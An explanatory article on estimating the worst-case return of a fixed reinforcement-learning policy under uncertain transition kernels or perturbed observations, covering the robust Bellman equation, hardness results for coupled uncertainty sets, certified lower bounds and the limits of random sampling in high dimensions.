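# Estimating the Worst-Case Return of a Fixed Policy: Sampling, Local Solvers and Global Methods

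## The worst-case return of a fixed policy

The worst-case return of a fixed policy, or decision rule, is the lowest average reward the policy can earn when its environment differs, within stated limits, from the model of it. The term is used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act from numerical rewards, and in operations research, where analysts have used the same mathematics since the late 1940s for problems such as restocking a warehouse. It matters because people usually train and test a policy in a simulator or on a limited record of past events, and neither matches reality exactly. A robot's joints may be stiffer than the simulated ones, for example, or a sensor may read slightly off. A policy with an excellent score in the simulator may then do badly, and the worst-case return measures how badly it can do within the stated limits.

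### Policies, kernels and returns

The usual model is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, and a reward for each action in each state. At each time step, the agent (the program that acts) sees the current state, picks an action and collects the reward, and the process then moves at random to a next state. The transition kernel P gives the probabilities of these moves, where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to state s′ after action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

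A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of choosing action a in state s. Averaging the kernel over a fixed policy's choices gives a matrix P^π, whose entry for s and s′ is Σₐ π(a | s) P(s′ | s, a). Averaging the rewards in the same way gives a vector R^π with one entry per state. The result is a Markov chain, in which the state changes at random and there are no actions left to choose.

The return adds up the rewards, with later ones counting for less. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, so a policy that earns 1 at every step for ever has a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 when γ is 0.9. Let μ be the vector of starting probabilities. The t-th power of P^π gives the chances of being in each state after t steps, and the expected return is therefore

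J = μᵀ(R^π + γP^πR^π + γ²(P^π)²R^π + …) = μᵀ(I − γP^π)⁻¹R^π.

The second equality is the formula for a geometric series, with a matrix in place of a number. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) calls the inverse in the middle the occupancy matrix because its entries give the discounted number of visits the chain makes to each state from each starting state. For a small model, a computer can find J exactly by solving one system of linear equations. The amount of computation grows with the number of states.

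### Letting the kernel vary

All of this assumes that somebody knows P. In practice they estimate it, and the estimate is the nominal kernel. The return under it is the nominal return. Around the nominal kernel they draw an uncertainty set U, which holds every kernel they regard as plausible. A simple version lets each probability differ from its estimate by at most some ε, with a larger ε for transitions that turn up rarely in the data. The worst-case return is then

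J_U = min J_P over all kernels P in U,

and the drop from the nominal return to the worst-case return is the penalty.

Researchers often describe this minimum as the work of a hypothetical adversary who picks P to make the policy's return as low as possible. In the basic model that Grand-Clément (2026) sets out in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, the adversary chooses one kernel before the process starts and keeps it throughout. If U is closed and bounded, a worst kernel exists because the return changes continuously with P, though several kernels can tie for worst.

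Computing J_U for a policy that somebody has already chosen is robust policy evaluation. Training a robust policy is a larger problem, in which the designer looks for the π with the highest worst-case return:

max over π of min over P in U of J_P.

Someone training a policy has to decide whether it should randomize and whether it should use memory. These questions don't arise in evaluation, because the policy is already fixed. One of Grand-Clément's examples has only two possible kernels. The first action always leads to the good state under one kernel, and the second action does under the other. The best policy without memory chooses an action by tossing a coin at every visit. A policy with memory can toss a coin once, then use the state it reaches to determine which action to take from then on. At γ = 0.9, his formulas give a worst-case return of about 2.4 for the policy without memory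 and about 4.3 for the policy with memory.

Evaluation is still part of training, however. At each update, the algorithm that Li, Kuhn and Sutter (2023) propose in *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* first searches for a nearly worst kernel for the current policy, then adjusts the policy to improve its return under that kernel. If the search misses the bad kernels, the algorithm trains the policy against less harmful ones.

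Finding the worst-case return is difficult because J is generally not convex in P. A convex function curves upwards like a bowl, so moving downhill always leads to the lowest point. J depends on products of transition probabilities, with two factors for a reward two steps away and three for a reward three steps away, so it can have several separate local minima, which are points lower than everything near them. The worst-case return is the value of J at the global minimum, the lowest point anywhere in U. For some uncertainty sets, computing this value exactly is NP-hard, which in practice means that no known method handles every large case in reasonable time.

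### Altered transitions and altered observations

So far the adversary has changed how the world behaves, for example by making a load heavier, a floor slicker, or a disease progress faster than the records suggested. It can instead change only what the agent observes. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car's GPS reading, which may be off by some metres without any change in the car's actual position.

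In that model, the adversary shows the agent a state ŝ from a permitted neighbourhood of the true state s, and the policy acts on ŝ. The probability of moving from s to s′ becomes Σₐ π(a | ŝ) P(s′ | s, a), which differs from P^π above only in that the policy receives ŝ instead of s. The adversary can therefore make the agent act in s as it would in a nearby state, but it cannot change the effects of the agent's actions. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated the possible damage in a small grid maze, using a policy they had computed exactly, without a neural network. The agent originally went straight to its target, but when the adversary could shift its reported position by one cell, the agent repeatedly walked into a trap.

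The limits on the adversary vary between papers. *CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) caps the size of the disturbance at each time step. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) caps the total over a whole episode, so an adversary that makes large disturbances early can disturb less later. In both settings, the worst-case return is the minimum over all permitted disturbances.

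### Upper bounds and certified lower bounds

Suppose a tester tries a few thousand permitted perturbations and the lowest return is 0.7. The worst-case return is then at most 0.7, because the minimum over the whole set cannot exceed the value at any member. It could be 0.69 or 0.1, since the search does not measure the return under perturbations it never tried. Any method that works by finding bad examples, whether by random sampling or optimisation, gives only an upper bound on the worst-case return.

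Errors in the search therefore always bias the estimated worst-case return upward. A weak or badly tuned search finds a milder perturbation than the worst one, which makes the policy look safer than it is. Zhang and colleagues showed this with two simulated walking robots, Ant and HalfCheetah. An earlier attack on the robots' observations, which the field regarded as strong, brought them almost to a standstill. Their reward was still positive, though less than a tenth of normal, and a tester could have taken it for the worst case. Zhang and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train an adversary, which made the robots move away from their goal and collect large negative rewards.

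(There is one exception to the rule about direction. It needs the exact return of each perturbation, and with a simulator testers only have averages over a limited number of episodes. The lowest of many noisy averages can dip below the true worst case by luck. Running the chosen perturbation again on fresh episodes takes care of that.)

A certified lower bound is a number proved to be no higher than the worst-case return. The proof must cover every permitted perturbation, including those nobody has thought of. Wu and colleagues motivate such proofs with the history of attacks on learned policies, in which designers publish a defence, others publish a stronger attack that gets round it, and the cycle has no clear stopping point. A certified lower bound provides one, at least for the perturbations in the stated set.

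The worst-case return lies between the certified lower bound and the return measured under attack. Wu and colleagues use attacks to see how loose their certificates are. A bound far below the true value is still correct, but it may lead someone to throw away a good policy. A certificate also applies only to the policy it was computed for. In *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the certified agents act on deliberately noisy observations. On two of the test tasks, Pong and Cartpole, their guaranteed reward was higher than what the ordinary agents earned under attack. This is good evidence that the guarantees are nontrivial, but they don't cover the ordinary agents.

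### An example with one unknown

A very small problem shows all of these quantities together. The system starts in a fixed state and moves to state A with probability ξ, otherwise to state B. At A a loss of 1 occurs with probability ξ. At B a loss of 0.6 occurs with probability 1 − ξ. Then the episode ends, so discounting plays no part, and the policy is already folded into these probabilities. The return is 1 minus the expected loss:

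J(ξ) = 1 − ξ² − 0.6(1 − ξ)².

All three transitions depend on the same unknown ξ, much as several medical risks might depend on a patient's general health. The nominal value of ξ is 0.3, and the adversary may set it anywhere from 0.2 to 0.7.

| ξ | Expected loss through A | Expected loss through B | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.040 | 0.384 | 0.576 |
| 0.3 (nominal) | 0.090 | 0.294 | 0.616 |
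| 0.375 | 0.141 | 0.234 | 0.625 |
| 0.55 | 0.303 | 0.122 | 0.576 |
| 0.7 | 0.490 | 0.054 | 0.456 |

The return J peaks at ξ = 0.375 and falls on both sides, so each end of the interval is a local minimum. Suppose gradient descent starts at the nominal value, ξ = 0.3, to search for the worst case. The slope of J is 1.2 − 3.2ξ, which is 0.24 at that point, so the method lowers ξ until it reaches the limit at 0.2, where the return is 0.576. No small permitted change would reduce the return further, but the true worst case, 0.456, is at the upper end of the interval. A tester would infer a penalty of 0.040 from the local answer, when the real penalty is 0.160, four times as large.

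Any start above 0.375 would have led to the right answer, but the natural starting point is the nominal value, which here lies below 0.375. A similar failure seems to occur in less artificial problems. On a 25-cell grid world with linked uncertainties, Li, Kuhn and Sutter found that a descent method gave milder worst cases than a randomised method when the uncertainty set was small, and they suspect that local optima were the cause.

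We can get a lower bound by letting each of the three transitions have its own ξ between 0.2 and 0.7, instead of requiring them to share one. The adversary then chooses ξ = 0.7 at A, where the expected loss is 0.7, and ξ = 0.2 at B, where it is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. Because the expected loss is higher at A, the adversary sends the system there with the highest allowed probability, 0.7. The overall expected loss is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.48 = 0.634, so the return is 0.366. This bound is valid because the enlarged set still contains every kernel that a single ξ can produce. It is also pessimistic, because the kernel that gives this return uses ξ = 0.7 at A and ξ = 0.2 at B.

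Heck, Quatmann and colleagues (2025) study a closely related problem in *Generalized Parameter Lifting*, a paper on checking Markov chains with unknown probabilities. In their example, the chance of reaching a target state is p(1 − p)q, with p between 0.3 and 0.6 and q between 0.6 and 0.7. If reaching the target counts as a failure and avoiding it earns a reward of 1, the worst-case return is 0.825, at p = 0.5 and q = 0.7. That single setting is enough to refute the claim that the return always stays above 0.85. Proving that it always stays above 0.8 takes more work. Letting the two occurrences of p take different values gives a lower bound of 0.706, which is too loose, so Heck and colleagues split the range of p at 0.4 and bound each piece separately. The bound is 0.804 on one piece, which is sufficient, and 0.748 on the other, which needs further splitting. The whole proof takes at least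 six separate bounds.

Splitting the interval for ξ tightens the bound in the same way. If the interval is split at its midpoint, 0.45, and the three transitions vary independently within each half, the return is at least 0.526 in the lower half and at least 0.411 in the upper half. This raises the certified lower bound for the whole interval from 0.366 to 0.411. Evaluating the policy at ξ = 0.7 gives a return of 0.456, which removes the lower half from the search because every return there is higher.

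A tester could also draw ξ uniformly at random, without using slopes or proofs. The return is below the local solver's 0.576 whenever ξ is above 0.55. These values cover a length of 0.15 in an interval of length 0.5, so a single draw finds a lower return than the local solver with probability 0.3. At least one of ten draws does so with probability 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.97. The draws rarely land on the exact worst case, but the lowest return among ten is typically around 0.489. That is much better than the local solver's answer and a good result for ten evaluations of a one-line formula. It depends on there being only one unknown, and the advantage fades quickly as the number of uncertain probabilities grows.

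## Which perturbation sets make the worst case computable

Computing the worst-case return is about as easy as computing an ordinary return for some uncertainty sets and NP-hard for others. The difficulty depends mostly on whether a perturbation at one state restricts the perturbations available at the others, and little on the size of the set.

### Sets that treat each state separately

The kernel's next-state probabilities for one state and action form a row. An uncertainty set is rectangular by state-action pair ("sa-rectangular") if the adversary can choose each row independently from its own set of permitted rows. It is rectangular by state ("s-rectangular") if the adversary chooses independently for each state, though the rows for different actions in one state may share a limit. A set is s-rectangular if combining the rows for some states from one permitted kernel with the rows for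 the remaining states from another always gives a permitted kernel. A set in which several transitions depend on one unknown ξ fails this test.

Suppose a machine earns 1 per step while it works and nothing while it is broken. Under the nominal kernel, a working machine keeps working with probability 0.9, and a broken one returns to work with probability 0.5. There is only one action. With γ = 0.9, the nominal return from a working start is 8.594. If the adversary can independently change each probability by up to 0.1, the perturbation set is rectangular. The adversary lowers both probabilities, and the return falls to 7.188, a penalty of 1.406.

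### The robust Bellman equation

Grand-Clément shows that evaluating a fixed policy over a rectangular set is an ordinary decision process with the adversary as the agent. The states stay the same. The adversary's action in state s is its choice of rows for s, its reward is the negative of the policy's reward, and the next state is drawn according to the chosen rows. The set must be rectangular because, in an ordinary decision process, the agent's choice in one state never limits its choice in another.

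Let v(s) be the worst-case return from state s. It satisfies the robust Bellman equation,

v(s) = min over permitted rows for s of Σₐ π(a | s) [R(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)].

For the machine, this gives v(working) = 1 + 0.9 × (0.8 v(working) + 0.2 v(broken)) and v(broken) = 0.9 × (0.4 v(working) + 0.6 v(broken)). The solution is v(working) = 7.188 and v(broken) = 5.625.

To solve a larger problem, a computer starts from any guess for v, substitutes it into the right-hand side, and repeats with the result. This works because the right-hand side is a contraction, meaning it brings any two guesses closer together. If two guesses differ by at most δ in every state, then for any given rows the results differ by at most γδ, because the right-hand side averages the guesses and multiplies by γ. Taking the minimum over the same rows for both guesses cannot increase this bound. Each pass therefore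 multiplies the error by at most γ. Cutting the error a thousandfold takes 66 passes at γ = 0.9 and 688 at γ = 0.99.

The return is still a non-convex function of the whole kernel, but each pass holds v fixed and minimises an expression that is linear in the rows. This minimisation is quick for the usual shapes of set, and the permitted rows need not form a convex set. The resulting kernel is the worst one for every starting distribution.

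### A formula for L_p balls

A common choice is to let each row lie within a distance β_sa of its nominal value in the L_p norm, which is the sum of absolute differences for p = 1 and the ordinary straight-line distance for p = 2. In this case, the minimum has a formula. Kumar and colleagues quote it from earlier work:

J_U = J − γ σ_q(v) Σ_{s,a} d(s) π(a | s) β_sa.

Here d(s) is the discounted number of visits to s under the nominal kernel, and v solves the robust Bellman equation. σ_q(v) measures how much v varies across states. It is the smallest L_q norm obtainable by subtracting the same constant from every entry of v, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. For p = 2 this is the square root of the summed squared deviations from the mean, and for p = 1 it is half the difference between the largest and smallest values of v. The penalty is large when the policy often visits states with uncertain transitions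 and v varies widely across states.

In the machine example, a shift of 0.1 changes two entries of a row by 0.1 each, so the L₂ radius is 0.141. The spread of v is 1.105 and the discounted visits add up to 10. The penalty is therefore 0.9 × 1.105 × 10 × 0.141 = 1.406, the same as before. If the actions in a state share one radius β_s, the sum over actions becomes β_s times the L_q norm of the policy's action probabilities.

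The v on the right of the formula is the robust solution, so it still has to be found by iteration. The formula also assumes radii small enough that no probability turns negative. If a nominal row contains a zero, as most rows do in a grid world, no positive radius is small enough, and the adversary must be constrained further, which changes the formula.

### When perturbations share a budget

Now suppose that the adversary lowers the machine's two probabilities by x and y, with x² + y² ≤ 0.1², so a larger error in one lowers the limit on the other. If the machine starts out working, the worst choice is x ≈ 0.095 and y ≈ 0.032, which gives a return of 7.483. If it starts out broken, the worst choice is x ≈ 0.083 and y ≈ 0.055. No single kernel is worst from both states, so the two worst-case returns do not satisfy the same recursion.

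Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces*, point out that the recursion still converges for general sets, but its limit need not be the worst-case return. For the machine it converges to 7.188 again, because it uses the full 0.1 in each state, which no permitted kernel does. This limit solves the dynamic version of the problem, in which the adversary can pick a new kernel at every step after seeing the state. Li (2025) contrasts this version with the usual one in *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*.

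Grand-Clément proves that the recursion for the best policy's worst-case return is correct for all rewards, starting distributions and discount factors only if the convex hull of the uncertainty set is s-rectangular. With just one action, there is no policy to optimise, so the theorem also applies to evaluation.

The failed recursion still gives a certified lower bound on the worst-case return over a coupled set, like the bound found earlier by giving each transition its own ξ. It computes the worst-case return over the set's rectangular hull, which is the smallest rectangular set that contains it and lets the adversary combine any rows that are individually possible. For the machine, the bound is 7.188, which overstates the penalty by 27 per cent.

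Kumar and colleagues argue that rectangular sets are far too pessimistic in large problems, and they support this by comparing the volume of a ball with that of the cube around it. A disc fills 79 per cent of the square around it, but a ball in 10 dimensions fills only 0.25 per cent of its cube, and in 20 dimensions about one part in 40 million. Treating each state-action pair as one dimension, they conclude that almost all of the rectangular hull consists of kernels with large errors in many rows at once, a combination they consider very unlikely.

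The hull's pessimism depends on how much further it lets the adversary lower the return than the ball does. The volumes are correct but measure this poorly, because the adversary needs only one bad kernel. For small perturbations the return is almost linear in the kernel, so the penalty over the hull is at most √n times the penalty over the ball, where n is the number of state-action pairs. With 100 pairs, the hull could overstate the penalty tenfold. That may make the bound useless, but the overstatement grows no faster than √n, which is far slower than exponential growth.

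### Coupling through shared factors

Some coupled sets keep the recursion intact. Goyal and Grand-Clément (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, study one in which every row is a mixture of a few shared distributions, called factors:

P(s′ | s, a) = Σᵢ u_sa(i) wᵢ(s′).

The weights u are known, and each uncertain factor w comes from its own set, independently of the others. Changing a factor changes every row that uses it, so the rows are coupled. For example, with two states, one action and one factor, both rows must be identical, whereas the rectangular hull lets them differ.

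The recursion remains valid despite this coupling, provided that rewards depend only on the current state and action. For a given v, the worst version of a factor is the one with the lowest average of v over next states, and this version is the worst for every row that uses the factor. Adding one extra state per factor also makes the problem rectangular. The process first moves to a factor's state with the known probabilities, and the adversary then chooses that factor's distribution over next states. The enlarged problem has discount factor √γ because each original step now takes two.

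Grand-Clément later proved that the worst-case return over a factor set equals the worst-case return over its rectangular hull. The hull's lower bound is therefore exact, and the coupling doesn't make the worst case milder. In the 2018 paper's numerical examples, Goyal and Grand-Clément found that small parameter changes could greatly reduce the return of the policy optimal for the nominal kernel. They also found that policies trained against factor sets did better than policies trained against an s-rectangular set, both in the worst case and under the nominal kernel. Coupling alone cannot explain that advantage, since the factor set's own hull would have given the same results. The rectangular set in the comparison must have contained different kernels from the hull.

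If rewards also depend on the next state, evaluation becomes NP-hard even with a single factor. Grand-Clément found a short proof with the help of ChatGPT. In the proof, the states are the vertices of a graph, and every row of the kernel is the same distribution p, which the adversary chooses. A move earns 0 if an edge joins the old vertex to the new one, and 1 otherwise. With γ = 1/2 and no reward on the first step, the return is the probability that two independent draws from p are not neighbours. The adversary minimises this by spreading p evenly over the largest clique, a group of vertices that are all joined to one another. Two draws then fail to be neighbours only if they are the same vertex, so the worst-case return is 1/ω, where ω is the size of the largest clique. Computing the worst-case return would therefore give ω, which is NP-hard to compute.

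### Why coupled sets are hard in general

The best-known hardness result dates from 2013, when Wolfram Wiesemann, Daniel Kuhn and Berç Rustem proved that evaluating a fixed policy is strongly NP-hard when linear inequalities define a coupled set. "Strongly" means that the problem stays hard even if all the numbers in it are small. Their proof turns a 0/1 integer program into an evaluation problem. The program has integer coefficients and unknowns x₁, …, xₙ, each 0 or 1, and the task is to decide whether some choice of x satisfies both Fx ≤ g and cᵀx ≤ ζ.

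The decision process has one action, so the policy has nothing to decide. Each xⱼ becomes a probability ξⱼ anywhere between 0 and 1, and the uncertainty set contains the kernels with Fξ ≤ g. Kumar and colleagues list the states as bⱼ, bⱼ⁰ and bⱼ¹ for each unknown, plus c₀ and a final state τ. One way to connect them is as follows:

1. From bⱼ, the process moves to bⱼ¹ with probability ξⱼ and otherwise to bⱼ⁰.
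2. State bⱼ¹ pays cⱼ. It leads to c₀ with probability 1 − ξⱼ and otherwise to τ.
3. State bⱼ⁰ pays nothing. It leads to c₀ with probability ξⱼ and otherwise to τ.
4. State c₀ pays a very large reward M and leads to τ, where nothing more happens.

From bⱼ, the process reaches c₀ with probability 2ξⱼ(1 − ξⱼ), which is zero only if ξⱼ is exactly 0 or 1. If all N = 3n + 2 states are equally likely starting points, the return is

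J(ξ) = [K + γcᵀξ + 2γ²M Σⱼ ξⱼ(1 − ξⱼ)] / N,

where K does not depend on ξ. The adversary wants a low return, so it has to avoid fractional values and then make the cost cᵀξ small.

The integer program has a solution exactly when the worst-case return is at most (K + γζ)/N. If x is a solution, setting ξ = x gives a return within this bound. Conversely, suppose some ξ gives a return within the bound. If M is large enough, every ξⱼ must be very close to 0 or 1, because otherwise the last term alone would push the return above the bound. Rounding each ξⱼ to the nearer value then changes each side of the inequalities by less than 1. All the coefficients are integers, so the rounded values still satisfy Fx ≤ g and cᵀx ≤ ζ. A fast method for evaluating policies over all such sets would therefore solve every 0/1 integer program quickly.

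The proof depends on two couplings: the same ξⱼ controls three states, and F links the different unknowns. If the adversary could choose every row separately, it would send both bⱼ⁰ and bⱼ¹ straight to τ and never incur M.

Grand-Clément presents another proof, adapted from Joel Goh and coauthors, which starts from the problem of finding a tour that visits every vertex of a graph once and returns to the start. The adversary chooses probabilities along the edges. The probabilities out of each vertex must sum to 1, and so must the probabilities into it. Only the starting vertex gives a reward, so the adversary tries to delay the next visit to it. With n vertices, the constraint on incoming probabilities keeps the average delay to at most n steps. The policy's return can be as low as 1/(1 − γⁿ) only if a tour exists.

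### Does a single ball escape?

Kumar and colleagues argue that these results do not apply to one L_p ball around the whole kernel, like the disc in the machine example. The reduction from integer programming needs a set with many linear inequalities, but a ball has only one constraint, and its surface is curved for p > 1. For p = 1, they say the closest integer program has the single constraint x₁ + … + xₙ ≤ g and can be solved by sorting the costs. They add that the reduction lets probabilities range from 0 to 1, while realistic radii are small.

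They are right that the 2013 reduction doesn't cover these sets, but a different reduction might, so this doesn't prove that evaluation over a ball is easy. At that point in the paper, they conclude only that such problems are "potentially tractable". The number of constraints is also an unreliable guide to difficulty. An L₁ ball in d dimensions can be written as one norm constraint or as 2^d linear inequalities, and the clique proof needs no constraint on p except that it be a probability distribution.

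The conference version, *Non-rectangular Robust MDPs with Normed Uncertainty Sets* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), claims only a polynomial-time evaluation algorithm for L₁ balls. L₁ is easier because the search reduces to a finite set of candidates. Once the adversary has divided its budget β among the rows, the remaining problem is rectangular, and the worst kernel shifts every row in the same direction. For a given direction, the penalty is a ratio of two linear functions of the division, so it is greatest at a corner of the permitted region. For L₁, this means putting the whole budget on one state-action pair. The same reasoning applied to the direction shows that the adversary should move probability β/2 from one next state to another. With 128 states and 8 actions, that leaves about 17 million candidates, each quick to check.

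With an L₁ budget of 0.2, for instance, the adversary uses all of it on the working machine and lowers its probability by 0.1, which gives a return of 7.534. Under L₂, the region of possible divisions has a curved boundary, so there is no finite list of corners to check. The worst division, 0.095 and 0.032, lies partway along that boundary. The earlier paper handles p = 2 with a binary search, but each step relies on an approximate eigenvector method, which leaves the complexity of the L₂ case open.

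### Evaluating a policy and finding the best one

Li's paper shows that evaluating a policy can be easy even when finding the best one is hard. His uncertainty set contains only two kernels, with no mixtures between them, and the process runs for a fixed number of steps. A policy's worst-case return is therefore the lower of its returns under the two kernels, each found by solving one linear system. This takes polynomial time even if the kernels differ at many states, which makes the set non-rectangular.

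Finding the best policy for the same two kernels is NP-hard. Li proves this by reduction from the problem of dividing a list of numbers into two groups with equal sums. At each step the policy chooses between two actions. Under one kernel, the first action loses the next number on the list and the second loses nothing. The other kernel swaps these losses. The worst-case loss is the larger of the total losses under the two kernels. A deterministic policy can reduce it to half the list's sum only if an equal division exists. Tossing a coin at every step would also achieve half, so for randomised policies Li adds a second choice with an extra loss that a policy can avoid only by not randomising.

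The integer-programming and tour proofs show the opposite combination. The problems they construct have only one action, so there is no policy to find, and the only difficulty is finding the worst kernel.

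## Random sampling of perturbations

Random sampling works for coupled sets as well as rectangular ones. A tester draws N permitted perturbations at random, finds the policy's return under each, and reports the lowest. The tester needs a way to draw from the set, but the return need not be convex or even smooth.

Sampling from an L₂ ball around the whole kernel is simple. The tester generates an independent normal random number for every entry of the kernel and subtracts each row's average, so that each perturbed row still sums to 1. The tester then scales the whole array to length β, the radius of the ball, and adds it to the nominal kernel. The resulting perturbation has a uniformly random direction. (A uniform draw from the ball would also have a random length, but in many dimensions nearly all of a ball's volume lies just under its surface.) For awkwardly shaped sets, the tester may have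 to draw from a larger, simpler set and discard any draws that fall outside the original set. In a four-parameter example from *STORX* (2026), which describes software for designing mechanical structures, only 10 of 22 random designs met the constraints.

The reported minimum may be too high because the tester drew too few perturbations to find a bad one. Any errors in the returns computed for each perturbation tend to make the reported minimum too low.

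### The minimum of noisy returns

In a small model the tester can compute each return exactly, so the second error disappears. With a simulator, the tester estimates each return by averaging over a limited number of episodes, so each estimate is noisy. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the lowest one is biased downward. Suppose perturbation k has the lowest true return of those drawn. The reported minimum is never higher than the estimate for k, and it is lower whenever another perturbation has a lower estimate. Its expected value is therefore at most the true return under k.

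The bias can be large. Suppose that none of 299 perturbations affects the policy, and its true return is always 10. If single episodes have a standard deviation of 2 and the tester runs 100 for each perturbation, each average has a standard error of 0.2. The lowest of the 299 averages is typically about 9.4, which is 2.9 standard errors below the true return, so the tester reports a penalty of 0.6 when the true penalty is zero. Running four times as many episodes per perturbation halves this bias, while drawing more perturbations increases it slightly.

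Running fresh episodes for the selected perturbation removes this bias. But the tester chose that perturbation partly because its original episodes had unluckily low returns, so it may not be the worst of those drawn. The two errors have opposite signs but need not cancel.

### How many draws

Control engineers worked out a sample size in the 1990s. They wanted to know how badly a controller could perform when some properties of the controlled system were uncertain, and many exact versions of that question are NP-hard. Khargonekar and Tikku (1996), in *Randomized algorithms for robust control analysis and synthesis have polynomial complexity*, showed that the computation shrinks dramatically if the engineer accepts a high degree of confidence in place of a guarantee. Tempo, Bai and Dabbene (1997), in *Probabilistic robustness analysis*, derived explicit sample sizes. Chen and Zhou (2008),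 in *Order Statistics and Probabilistic Robust Control*, credit the two groups with finding this bound independently:

N ≥ ln(1/δ) / ln(1/(1 − ε)).

If this many perturbations are drawn independently and their returns are computed exactly, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at most a fraction ε of the sampled distribution has a return below the minimum found.

The proof starts from the fraction ε of perturbations with the lowest returns. A single draw misses this group with probability 1 − ε, so all N draws miss it with probability (1 − ε)ᴺ. If at least one draw lands in the group, at most a fraction ε of the distribution has a return below the sampled minimum. Requiring (1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ δ and taking logarithms gives the formula.

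The formula gives 299 draws for ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, and 6,905 for ε = δ = 0.001. The proof does not depend on the number of uncertain probabilities, so these counts are sufficient whether the model has two states or 2,000. Chen and Zhou add that the formula cannot be improved if the return has a continuous distribution.

The tester must fix the policy before drawing the kernels, because using the same 299 kernels to pick the best of many policies favours one that happens to do well on them. In *Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems*, Alamo, Tempo and colleagues (2013) handle a finite list of candidates by adding up their failure probabilities. For 100 policies, this means replacing δ by δ/100, which raises the number of kernels needed from 299 to only 757.

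### Why this is a bound on a quantile

The guarantee limits the fraction of perturbations that give a lower return than the reported minimum, but not how much lower that return can be. After 299 draws, a tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that at most 1 per cent of perturbations from the same distribution would give a lower return, but an adversary would choose from that 1 per cent.

*Why does Monte Carlo fail to work properly in high-dimensional optimization problems?* (2016) gives an example where the difference is severe. A function on a ball of radius 100 has a local minimum of −0.5 on one side and a global minimum of −1 on the other. Only points in a thin cap, at most 1 unit deep, lead downhill to the global minimum. In 10 dimensions, the cap holds about one part in 19 billion of the ball's volume. Random sampling will almost certainly miss it, and so will starting a local solver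 from many random points, even though the 299-draw guarantee still holds.

Turning the quantile into a bound on the worst case requires extra assumptions. *Performance Bounds for the Scenario Approach* (Mohajerin Esfahani, Sutter and Lygeros, 2013) assumes a limit L on how fast the outcome can change with the perturbation. For a fixed policy, every kernel within distance r of the worst one then has a return within Lr of the worst-case return, so the sample needs only one draw from that neighbourhood. The neighbourhood's probability replaces ε in the formula. In an n-dimensional ball of radius β, this probability is at most (r/β)ⁿ under uniform sampling. For r = β/2 and n = 20, it is less than one in a million, and 95 per cent confidence requires more than 3 million draws. The required number of draws grows exponentially with n, whereas the number needed for the quantile does not depend on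 n.

Assif P. K., Chatterjee and Banavar (2019), in *Scenario approach for minmax optimization with emphasis on the nonconvex case*, measured the effect on a problem with a known answer. With their decision variable at its best value and costs converted to returns, the adversary picks a point in the cube [−1, 1]ⁿ, and the return is the square of the point's largest coordinate, ignoring signs. The worst case is 0, at the centre. With a million uniform draws, the lowest return was about 0.25 in 20 dimensions and around 0.5 in 50. In 20 dimensions, a cube with half the side length has 1/2²⁰ of the volume, about a millionth, so the most central of a million points has a largest coordinate of about 0.5 and a return of about 0.25.

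Random sampling eventually approaches the worst-case return. For this to hold, the chance that every draw misses the near-optimal region must shrink to zero as draws accumulate (*Derivative-free optimization methods*, 2019, a survey). But *Improving exploration strategies in large dimensions and rate of convergence* (2022) shows that in large dimensions convergence is much slower than the classical estimates suggest. Replacing random points with more evenly spread ones helps noticeably only in small dimensions.

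### Random kernels in high dimension

For the L₂ ball around a kernel, a short calculation shows how much of the worst case sampling finds. If β is small, the return is nearly linear in the kernel. Adding Δ(s, a, s′) to each probability changes the return by about

γ Σ d(s) π(a | s) Δ(s, a, s′) v(s′),

where the sum runs over s, a and s′, and the discounted visits d and the returns v are both those of the nominal kernel. Since each row of Δ adds up to zero, subtracting the average of v from every v(s′) makes no difference. The change is therefore the inner product of Δ with a fixed array G, whose entries are γ d(s) π(a | s) (v(s′) − v̄).

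The largest possible drop is β‖G‖, which the adversary gets by pointing Δ directly against G. Any other perturbation of length β produces a drop of β‖G‖ times the cosine of its angle to that direction.

For a random direction in high dimension, the cosine is nearly always close to zero. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, prove that random directions in n dimensions are almost perpendicular, and that the deviations from a right angle, multiplied by √n, approach a standard normal distribution. The highest of N standard normal numbers is roughly √(2 ln N), so the best of N random perturbations achieves about

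√(2 ln N / n)

of the largest drop. Here n is the number of entries that can vary freely. Each of the SA rows (S states times A actions) has S entries that must keep the same sum, so n = SA(S − 1). With 128 states and 8 actions, n is 1,024 × 127 = 130,048. A million random kernels then reach about 1.5 per cent of the largest drop.

The formula slightly overstates the result, and it breaks down when ln N is not small compared with n. The table therefore uses the exact distribution of the cosine and gives the share of the largest drop that one draw in N exceeds.

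| Free dimensions n | 1,000 draws | 1 million draws |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 96% |
| 100 | 30% | 45% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 15% |
| 130,048 | 0.9% | 1.3% |

More draws hardly help in the last row. Doubling the share requires raising N to the fourth power, from a million draws to 10²⁴. Reaching half the largest drop would take more than 10^8,000 draws.

The quantile guarantee also holds in the 130,048-dimensional case, where 99 per cent of random directions lower the return by less than 0.65 per cent of the largest possible drop. The worst of 299 random draws typically lowers the return by about 0.8 per cent of the largest possible drop, which places it among the worst 1 per cent of perturbations.

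These figures assume that the linear approximation holds and that β is small enough that no perturbed probability turns negative. The shares will differ where curvature matters, but only very strong curvature would make random sampling adequate in the last row.

### Sampling only rank-one perturbations

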